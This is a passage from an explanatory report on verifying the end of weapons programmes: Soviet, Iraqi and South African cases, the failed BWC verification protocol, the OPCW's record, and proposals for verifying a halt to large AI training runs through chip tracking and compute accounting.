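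The process ended without a resolution, mainly because Russia never opened its military laboratories. In May 1995 it agreed in principle to allow visits that August, but a year later they had still not happened. Russia also did not give a full account of the old programme. The Americans and British presented confidential histories of their own past weapons work in April 1994, but the history Russia presented that October fell far short of what they expected.

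The return visits caused trouble too. Russian inspectors asked to see two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry's anger later contributed to the US rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC. The visits also let Russia respond to questions about its own programme with accusations about other countries' programmes. Russian officials claimed, for instance, that derelict American buildings from before 1969 were a mothballed weapons capability.

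By then Washington and London had other issues with Yeltsin that they were more likely to resolve. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the Americans never answered. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for obstructing the talks until they failed, while VERTIC's author blames a lack of collective resolve. Both explanations can be true, since Russia could stall for three years only because the other governments let it.

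Outsiders learned more about the civilian institutes by paying for their conversion. American and European aid programmes brought Western scientists into once-secret laboratories, and Leitenberg thinks this gave real assurance that the work there had become legitimate. VERTIC's author was less impressed, because the programmes rarely revealed anything about the past and many of the old directors were still in charge. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reported that the military sites were still closed to outsiders. Russia's official position had by then become that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not say whether weapons work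 in the military laboratories had stopped, and allowed that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

### Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had powers that the trilateral teams lacked. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the inspections, and the IAEA handled the nuclear part. Inspectors could enter any site and question anyone. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Robert Kelley, who was an inspector in both Iraq and South Africa, calls this one of the most intrusive inspection regimes ever forced on a defeated state.

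Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA had inspected before the war. Within weeks, inspectors found secret facilities and tonnes of undeclared material. Iraq denied that it had made any biological weapons.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, including missiles and chemical and biological weapons. It apparently hoped to leave nothing to find and to hide how large its programmes had been. When it began to admit to the destruction in 1992, it could not prove that it had destroyed everything, because no inspectors had been present and it had kept too few records.

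Suppose a government says that it made 100 bombs and blew them all up in a pit. Inspectors dig up the pit and find pieces of about 80. The other 20 may have shattered or corroded beyond recognition, or they may be in a warehouse. Even finding pieces of all 100 would not settle the matter, because inspectors have only the government's word that it made no more than that. They need separate evidence of how many bombs the country made and how many it destroyed, and Iraq had damaged both kinds of evidence.

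UN weapons inspectors (UNSCOM) uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme partly by counting supplies. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mix for culturing bacteria, though its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. It could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The main plant, Al Hakam, had passed as an animal feed factory.

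The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large batch of documents. UN inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996, but still couldn't confirm Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its remaining agent in 1991. The amount of growth medium is a poor guide to how much agent was made, because the yield depends on how well the fermentation goes, and some of the medium may have spoiled or gone unused.

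The inspectors caused some of their own difficulties. In 1991 they feared that the Security Council might end the inspections early, so they destroyed equipment before they had examined it properly. Kelley regrets the loss of centrifuge rotors that would have shown how far Iraq's designs had progressed. The IAEA also contaminated some of its own samples and wrongly accused Iraq based on the results.

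Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. By early 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively. The IAEA's team, which had years of experience in the country, collected documents from Iraqi trading companies and established that there was no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, using captured documents and with many of Iraq's weapons scientists in custody. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no stocks of biological weapons, but even with the country under occupation it could conclude only that Iraq had "probably" destroyed its last bulk biological agent in the early 1990s. The group also thought that Saddam Hussein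 had wanted to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

Shortly before the war, VERTIC's author compared Iraq with Russia and called it "remotely possible" that both had truly ended their programmes. He thought distrust would continue, however, because neither had accounted for its past. Iraq turned out to have largely ended its programmes. Evasiveness is weaker evidence of a hidden weapon than it seemed in 2002, because a government may have other reasons for it. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security.

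### South Africa's uranium

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when its government decided to stop in November 1989. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction the following February. By September 1991 technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium in the bombs and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. These dates come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

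In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The government did not explain why it had the uranium, and the treaty did not require it to. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

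The IAEA's members asked it to check that the declaration was complete. Its inspectors began with a simple principle. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb explode. An enrichment plant splits the uranium fed into it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, known as tails. Enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235, so apart from any losses

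uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails

If a plant can account for less uranium-235 than it took in, the missing material might be in a secret store. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" of this kind at both of the country's enrichment plants. The more worrying one was at the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. The inspectors suspected that the discrepancy came from the figures for the tails, the waste left over from enrichment. The plant's managers had considered this waste almost worthless and had no formal programme for measuring it.

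The physicist Thomas Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how much this mattered:

- The pilot plant had left about 370,600 kilograms of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%.
- That average was uncertain by 0.071 percentage points (one standard deviation).
- The uncertainty in the uranium-235 was therefore 370,600 × 0.00071, or about 263 kilograms. Doubling it, to cover about 95% of the likely range, gives 526 kilograms.

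Cochran estimated that South Africa had declared about 88 to 105 kilograms less uranium than the calculation predicted. His figures imply that a simple bomb needs about 55 kilograms of uranium-235. The discrepancy was therefore nearly enough for two bombs, but the measurement error was large enough to hide material for nine, so the calculation could not establish whether South Africa's declaration was complete.

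The inspectors went back over the plant's history and found explanations that made the discrepancy much smaller. They also tried a separate method, working out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Their agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it had kept about fifteen years' worth, covering shutdowns, chemical losses, the performance of each stage and, from 1980, electricity consumption.

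In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, one inspector recalls reconstructing the plant's operations with hand calculators. He learned how much South Africa had declared only after finishing his own estimate, so he could not steer it towards the declared figure. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the records' paper and ink to check for forgery. The inspector had never doubted the records, because the record-keepers had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake. He also relied on the people who had run the plant and struggled with the unusual chemical losses its process caused. According to PNNL, he thought the inspectors would have had "no chance" without them.

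In September 1993 the IAEA announced that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's output matched the declaration. This finding allowed for normal uncertainty in the old records, so it did not rule out a small error. The agency was still examining the discrepancy at the other plant, which it had given lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched fuel.

### South Africa's bombs

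De Klerk disclosed the bomb programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials had finished destroying most of its secret documents. Much like Iraq, South Africa had destroyed evidence before admitting to the programme. Inspectors could still check its account because the uranium survived. They compared the transfer records of the Atomic Energy Corporation with those of the state arms company that had built the bombs, and found that all the highly enriched uranium had come back, so they could weigh it. For the other parts, they used what was left, including construction logs and the serial numbers on damaged components. Nobody had kept records of dismantling the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test.

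Before the announcement, inspectors had visited some of the programme's main sites without recognising what they were. In 1992 they asked to see a military range in the Kalahari desert, where their hosts showed them a metal shed that the air force used for storage. They correctly reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there, but did not mention the site's two deep shafts, which had been drilled for nuclear tests in the 1970s. They also inspected an abandoned laboratory called Building 5000, which the Atomic Energy Corporation described as a former reactor research facility. Cochran thinks early weapons manufacture probably took place there.

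The inspectors had grounds for suspicion, since South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could use. One inspector later said that if the government had not confessed, the agency would have had to raise the matter itself.

After the disclosure, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the programme, and Kelley reports that it granted every request. The two sides agreed in advance that inspectors would not ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete.

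Even with this cooperation, the IAEA took until 1995 to finish verifying the original declaration. Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency first reached the broader conclusion, its strongest finding, for 2010. South Africa still has a stock of highly enriched uranium, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024), so the agency must keep checking it.

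### The programmes nobody inspected

South Africa also had a secret chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1980s, known as Project Coast, although it had ratified the BWC in 1975. The government closed the programme in the early 1990s, before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, but no international body verified that the programme had ended.

Much of what the public knows came out by accident or through domestic inquiries. In 1997 police arrested the programme's former head, Wouter Basson, on drug charges and found trunks of Project Coast documents that he was not supposed to have. The following year the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, questioned scientists from the programme in public. Their testimony revealed a good deal about what they had made, but it could not rule out that cultures or copies of documents remained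 in private hands.

### Which conditions mattered

The same government ended South Africa's nuclear and biological weapons programmes at about the same time, which makes them useful to compare. The end of the nuclear programme was easier to verify, largely because of the properties of uranium. Uranium is hard to produce, and it decays so slowly that inspectors can still weigh it decades later. Bacteria can grow from a single vial, and heat or disinfectant destroys them. The comparison is imperfect because no inspectors examined the biological programme, so nobody knows how much they would have found.

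Measuring the uranium would not have been enough by itself, because the error in measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, was too large. The plant's records resolved most of that uncertainty. Iraq, by contrast, had withheld its most useful documents until 1995 and had few that could prove what it had destroyed in 1991.

Access to staff helped only where they could speak freely. South African engineers explained their plant's faults at length, but when staff at Koltsovo gave an honest answer, their superiors immediately overruled them.

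The hardest condition to create from outside is a government that wants inspectors to believe it. South Africa wanted to end its isolation and had already stopped, so it had little to lose by being open. Kelley estimates that investigating its weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, plus hundreds more on the uranium accounts. Nuclear inspections in Iraq took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995. Iraq's programme was larger, but much of the extra work went into overcoming obstruction. Cooperation also loses much of its value if it comes late. By the time Iraq opened up in 2003, it had already lost its credibility.

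When governments lied, defectors partly made up for the lack of cooperation. Pasechnik and Alibek exposed a Soviet programme whose existence satellites and spies had failed to prove, and Hussein Kamel's defection forced Iraq to disclose much of what it had withheld. Defectors were less able to show that a programme had ended. Pasechnik could describe Biopreparat as it was in 1989 but knew nothing first-hand about what it did after he left. Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons on his orders. He was largely right, but the inspectors could not confirm it. An insider can point inspectors to a building or a document as evidence of a violation, but inspectors who are told that the work has stopped must still prove that nothing remains.

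Three countries are too few to show which of these conditions is essential, especially because South Africa's nuclear programme met all of them.

| | Soviet Union (biological) | Iraq | South Africa (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it declared** | No weapons or weapons research, until 1992 | Very little at first, much more from 1995 | Its uranium in 1991, its bombs in 1993 |
| **What was true** | Dozens of institutes worked on weapons | Large programmes, with most of the hidden weapons destroyed in 1991 | Six bombs, dismantled by 1991 |
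| **What inspectors could see** | Some civilian sites, no military laboratories | Almost any site, but few records of the destruction | Every site they asked for, with production records and staff |
| **What settled the matter** | Defectors exposed the programme, but nothing has confirmed its end | The search after the 2003 invasion | Uranium accounts checked against plant records |
| **How long it took** | 17 years from the BWC's entry into force to an admission | 13 years | 2 years for the main finding, 19 for the broader conclusion |

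## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

British and American teams entered Soviet and Russian institutes under special arrangements between three governments, because the BWC gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and four other countries have a veto. In 1986 the members also agreed to exchange information each year about their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories, but nobody checks what they send. Governments tried from 1991 to 2001 to add inspections but failed, and they have still not agreed whether to try again.

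### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the treaty forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. These bans depend on the purpose of the work rather than the technique used. Article I does not list research among the banned activities, and the treaty does not say where research ends and development begins.

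Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains it as a ban on everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory may expose animals to airborne anthrax in a sealed chamber to test a vaccine, but not to find out how well the anthrax would kill soldiers. An inspector can measure the anthrax but has to infer the intention from the amounts, the records and other work in the building.

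The rule covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered or made yet. Replacing it with something easier to measure would lose that advantage, as a dispute in 1995 showed. According to Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, Russia proposed defining more than a dozen of the treaty's terms and setting threshold quantities for pathogens. A facility that held less than the threshold would count as compliant. That would have given inspectors a number to check, but a state could keep a small, lawful starter culture of bacteria and grow it into a large amount within days of deciding to use it.

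Ward, deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks, suspected that Russia wanted legal protection for weapons work it was still doing. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty only because it did not know what the words meant. Ward could not prove his suspicion, but the case against thresholds does not depend on Russia's motive.

### Twenty-one ways of looking

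In 1991 several governments wanted to start negotiating a verification system. The United States thought that no international inspectorate could verify the ban and would agree only to a technical study. A group of experts known as VEREX, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, carried out the study and met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 possible measures. On the group's first list, twelve were things a verifier could do from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting data on exports, requiring declarations and taking satellite photographs. The other nine needed people or instruments on site, and included interviews, audits, samples, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring.

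The experts judged each measure by how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. They also considered how much money, staff and equipment it would need, what legal and safety problems it would cause, and how far it would disrupt research or expose commercial secrets.

The experts agreed that governments could not rely on any single measure to determine whether a country was breaking the treaty, and they considered some measures inherently unable to distinguish prohibited from permitted work. They then examined five combinations, looking for measures that strengthened each other. One combination consisted of declarations, satellite photographs, visual inspection and information from other governments.

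Combining measures can help because inspectors can use what they learn from one to decide what to look for with another. UN inspectors in Iraq later did this when they followed up records of imported growth medium. The experts found that some combinations would improve the chance of telling prohibited from permitted work. But some weaknesses remained however they combined the measures, and a combination could make weaknesses worse.

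The experts concluded overall that some of the measures would help to strengthen the treaty. Supporters of inspections took this as permission to negotiate, while Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive". The wording allows both readings because every government in the group had to accept it. The experts did not propose a verification system, which was outside their mandate, and never claimed that any combination of measures could settle whether a country was complying.

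### The protocol

A special conference in 1994 set up a new group, again under Tóth, to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. Its mandate reflected different governments' aims. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, Russia wanted definitions, and developing countries wanted help with biotechnology and fewer restrictions on buying equipment. The talks began in 1995 and by 2001 had produced 343 pages full of brackets marking disagreements, so Tóth wrote a 218-page compromise.

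The compromise had three main parts. Governments would declare the facilities that would be most useful to someone making biological weapons. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared facilities, and would also make visits to clear up questions about a declaration, including whether a country had left a facility out. A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a facility, an alleged attack or a suspicious disease outbreak.

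Inspectors on these visits could not have taken samples, and the host country would have controlled what they saw. The microbiologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg defended the text in *Allergic Reaction*, shortly before the United States rejected it. She explained that inspectors would judge whether a facility's capabilities made sense for its stated purpose, and would not expect to find a weapon. If something looked wrong, governments could direct their satellites and spies at the facility.

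Several governments had tested such visits. For VEREX, the Netherlands and Canada inspected a large vaccine plant, and Britain inspected a pilot plant for making drugs. Both trials found that inspectors could have access without compromising commercial secrets. Rosenberg counts another 12 trial visits that governments reported during the negotiations, half involving more than one country or foreign observers. All 12 trials concluded that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States reported no trial.

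These results are good evidence that a visit need not harm a cooperative company. They are weaker evidence that a visit would expose a dishonest one, because the hosts were not trying to hide a weapons programme. The Soviet hosts in 1991 were trying to hide one, and their visitors left with suspicions rather than proof. But Rosenberg claimed only that the protocol would raise or remove suspicions.

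### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government would not accept the text and that no changes could fix it. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, U.S. State Department, 2001) gives his full statement.

Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities capable of work relevant to the treaty. Nobody could keep a complete list, so governments would declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. He called this "twice-removed randomness". To illustrate with invented numbers, if a country had 10,000 such facilities, declared 200 and received five visits a year, a weapons programme placed at random would have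 a 2% chance of being in a declared facility, and each declared facility would have a 2.5% chance of a visit in any year. Inspectors would reach the programme about once in 2,000 years. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley thought those countries the least likely to cheat.

Rosenberg answered that nobody would choose the site of a weapons programme at random. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government would ideally hide its weapons work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting notice. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would move the work somewhere secret and lose that cover, so visits could make cheating harder even if they never uncovered a violation.

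How much harder verification becomes depends on the size of the programme. The Soviet programme needed dozens of sites and used the kind of cover that MacEachin described. But Ward points out that equipment in a single room could grow enough bacteria for a devastating attack, and a government could hide one room without disguising it as a vaccine factory.

Rosenberg also thought the Americans were applying the wrong test. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the treaty effectively verifiable, but wanted enough openness to complicate cheating. She blamed American negotiators for much of the text's weakness. They had insisted on loopholes for biodefence laboratories, opposed declarations by production plants other than vaccine plants, and obtained the ban on sampling. Her criticisms of the negotiating were fair, but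 they do not show that the resulting text would have worked. In 2001 Mahley argued that it would fail even the easier test of complicating cheating, because it would do little to deter anyone.

His other main objection was that declarations could reveal secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and details of its defences could help an attacker get around them. Mahley argued that declarations covering all biodefence work would expose too much, but if some work was exempt, a cheat could hide weapons work under the same exemption. This is the most severe form of the transparency-security trade-off, since he was claiming that no level of openness would be both useful and safe.

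He also worried about companies. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal how the owner keeps costs down. A company that hid these details to protect itself might look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit that.

Rosenberg replied that the text already exempted many defence sites and most drug plants, and required no confidential information in declarations. American drug companies routinely admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that bought their products. European drug companies, some of them branches of the same multinationals, had helped their governments to support the protocol. Mahley had told Congress in 2000 that he expected the effect on American facilities to be "manageable". The protocol's defenders had the better evidence on business secrets,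 because they could point to trials and existing inspections. Outsiders could not judge Mahley's claim about biodefence, because the information needed to test it was secret.

According to the *Transcript* (2001) of his news conference later that day, Mahley denied that drug companies had lobbied his government into the decision. He conceded that investigating particularly suspicious places might have some value, though not in the way this protocol arranged it. Asked how the United States would strengthen the treaty instead, he suggested, among other things, "codes of ethics" to remind people of the ban. Joy had wanted a code to make verification work, but Mahley proposed one after rejecting a verification system.

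### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

The negotiations collapsed within weeks. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country at that session not to support the protocol. The delegations failed to agree on a final report because they were divided over whether it should blame the Americans.

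Ward thinks the protocol was already doomed. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which would have covered the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the earlier draft, which still had brackets around disputed passages. Several developing countries also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate controls on exports that could help a weapons programme.

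An earlier Russian proposal would have barred investigators from considering evidence from defectors, including what Pasechnik revealed about the Soviet programme.

Ward's evidence shows that agreement was further away than the American critics implied, but not that it was impossible. Ward himself says that China and others also attacked the chairman's compromise texts near the end of the talks on chemical weapons and on nuclear tests, won some concessions, and then accepted treaties. He thought the opposition was broader this time, but the United States withdrew before anyone could find out whether the others were bluffing.

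### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

Many negotiators took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. It came into force in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which routinely visits declared sites. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines a weapon by purpose, so a purpose-based ban does not by itself rule out inspections. The chemical treaty adds lists of chemicals that members must declare. Inspectors use the lists to determine where to go, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. The VEREX experts thought many of their measures would need similar lists of biological agents, but found them difficult to draw up.

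The larger difference between chemical and biological weapons is in the factories. Mahley pointed out that companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, for economic reasons, and that the ingredients are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant is therefore suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of any size could do weapons work, so leaving one off a list is not evidence of weapons work. According to Ward, a few kilograms of a biological agent, unlike a chemical one, could sicken or kill thousands of people, and a government no longer needs to keep a stockpile that inspectors might find.

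The two treaties overlap on toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Rosenberg noted that the chemical treaty therefore already covered some American biodefence facilities, and that it also covered most drug factories because they make their products by chemical methods. Under the same treaty, a member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The United States had accepted all this, which makes it harder to believe that milder visits under the BWC would have been intolerable.

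The OPCW has been good at checking what governments declare but much less able to find what they leave out. It monitored the destruction of every declared stockpile, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on a Syrian town in March 2017. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that was not then on the treaty's lists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

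In both cases routine inspections had checked whether a declaration was correct but had not established that it was complete. Challenge inspections are meant to find what a declaration leaves out, but no government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. This record supports Mahley's doubts about catching cheats, even for a technology that is easier to inspect than biology. But the inspectorate, which has no equivalent under the BWC, was still useful after the attacks because its laboratories and investigators could identify the chemicals and, in Syria, name the culprit.

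### Trying again

In 2022 the BWC's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block any agreement.

The United States seemed to change its position in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). No plan accompanied the speech. That December, the American delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement.

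The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes what happened there. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea. At the February and August 2026 sessions, American delegates argued about funding, legal wording and the scope of verification.

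AI could still make some old ideas more useful. VEREX considered monitoring publications and trade data, and software can now read far more of both than human analysts could in 1992. Fluegel writes that experts disagree about how much this would help, but that none expects AI to fill the gap alone. A weapons programme that publishes nothing and buys the same equipment as a vaccine company would leave little for the software to find. Even if the software found something suspicious, someone would still need permission to inspect the site.

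Nearly all diplomats agree that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another group, devoted to compliance and verification, but they disagree about what it should discuss. Under the draft as of February 2026, the group could consider "possible legally-binding measures". Some governments objected to the word "possible", because they think verification must be binding to work. Others wanted a binding core with voluntary measures around it. The United States wanted the group to look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted it to include Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. This linked the dispute about weapons inspections to one about access to technology, as had happened in 2001.

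The draft report nevertheless advanced quickly. Delegates had provisionally agreed on about 60% of the text at the start of the February session and 75% by the end. After the August session they had agreed on 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure includes passages that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and on the first day of the August session some of them refused to confirm those agreements in public. Governments can also withdraw their agreement to any part if they cannot agree on the whole. The remaining text included some of the hardest questions, such as when governments may refuse to export biological equipment. By then, though, delegates had used words from Article I to settle most of the passage on what the verification group could discuss.

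The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. In August the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference had warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". If the delegates agree, their report will go to the 2027 conference, and the new group can then begin to discuss what verification might involve. The next review conference after that is not due until 2032.

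## Could a halt to dangerous AI development be verified?

Like biotechnology, AI is widely used, and forbidden work can look much like permitted work. But building the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, in large buildings with substantial power supplies and cooling equipment. How far anyone could verify a halt therefore depends on what a state has promised to stop: large training runs, the deployment of certain models, or research on better methods.

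Developers create a model by training it, which means feeding it data and adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A cluster of that size would not fit in a garage, where McGinnis imagined people doing AI research.

A promise not to deploy a model is much harder to check. Once trained, a model can run on a few chips. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A company can publicly withdraw a model from sale, but Barnett calls proving that it has deleted every copy "an unsolved problem". He argues that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

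Research on better methods leaves the fewest traces, since much of it consists of ideas, code and small experiments. In 2025 Barnett studied the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide (reported in Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that specialists use as a unit of computing power. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works on a large model, which makes them easier to detect at that stage.

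*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a detailed draft treaty for a halt that covers both training and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which Scher and colleagues think could cause human extinction. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States could go on using existing models. The ban would be strict even by the standards of 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

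### Counting chips and finding data centres

Checking a limit on AI training starts with the supply of chips, which is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and three firms make the special memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Governments could halt production at any factory where this was impossible.

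Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and identified which companies owned 15.7 million of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, though the untraced chips probably have many different owners.

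Each state would then declare its data centres. Under the draft treaty, it would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Inspectors would check the chips against the declaration and install cameras to show whether any chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that such inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres.

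States would still have to search for undeclared sites, because a state could describe some sites accurately and leave out others. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and tends to have cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can have the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

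The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Enforcing the limit would depend on sales records, domestic police and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of verification, yet the eight proposals they reviewed gave more attention to monitoring declared sites.

### Checking what the chips did

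At a declared site, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted work without learning the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping called compute accounting, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares every job its chips ran and how long each one took.
2. Monitoring devices collect evidence that the operator cannot alter, such as power readings or a record of network traffic.
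3. The verifier picks some of the declared jobs. A secure data centre that both sides trust reruns them and reports whether the results match.
4. The verifier adds up the confirmed jobs and works out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run.

To verify a halt, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's chip time. According to the treaty proposal, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run of that size would take up only 4% of the month's total. Spread over a year, it would take up about 0.3% of the year's total.

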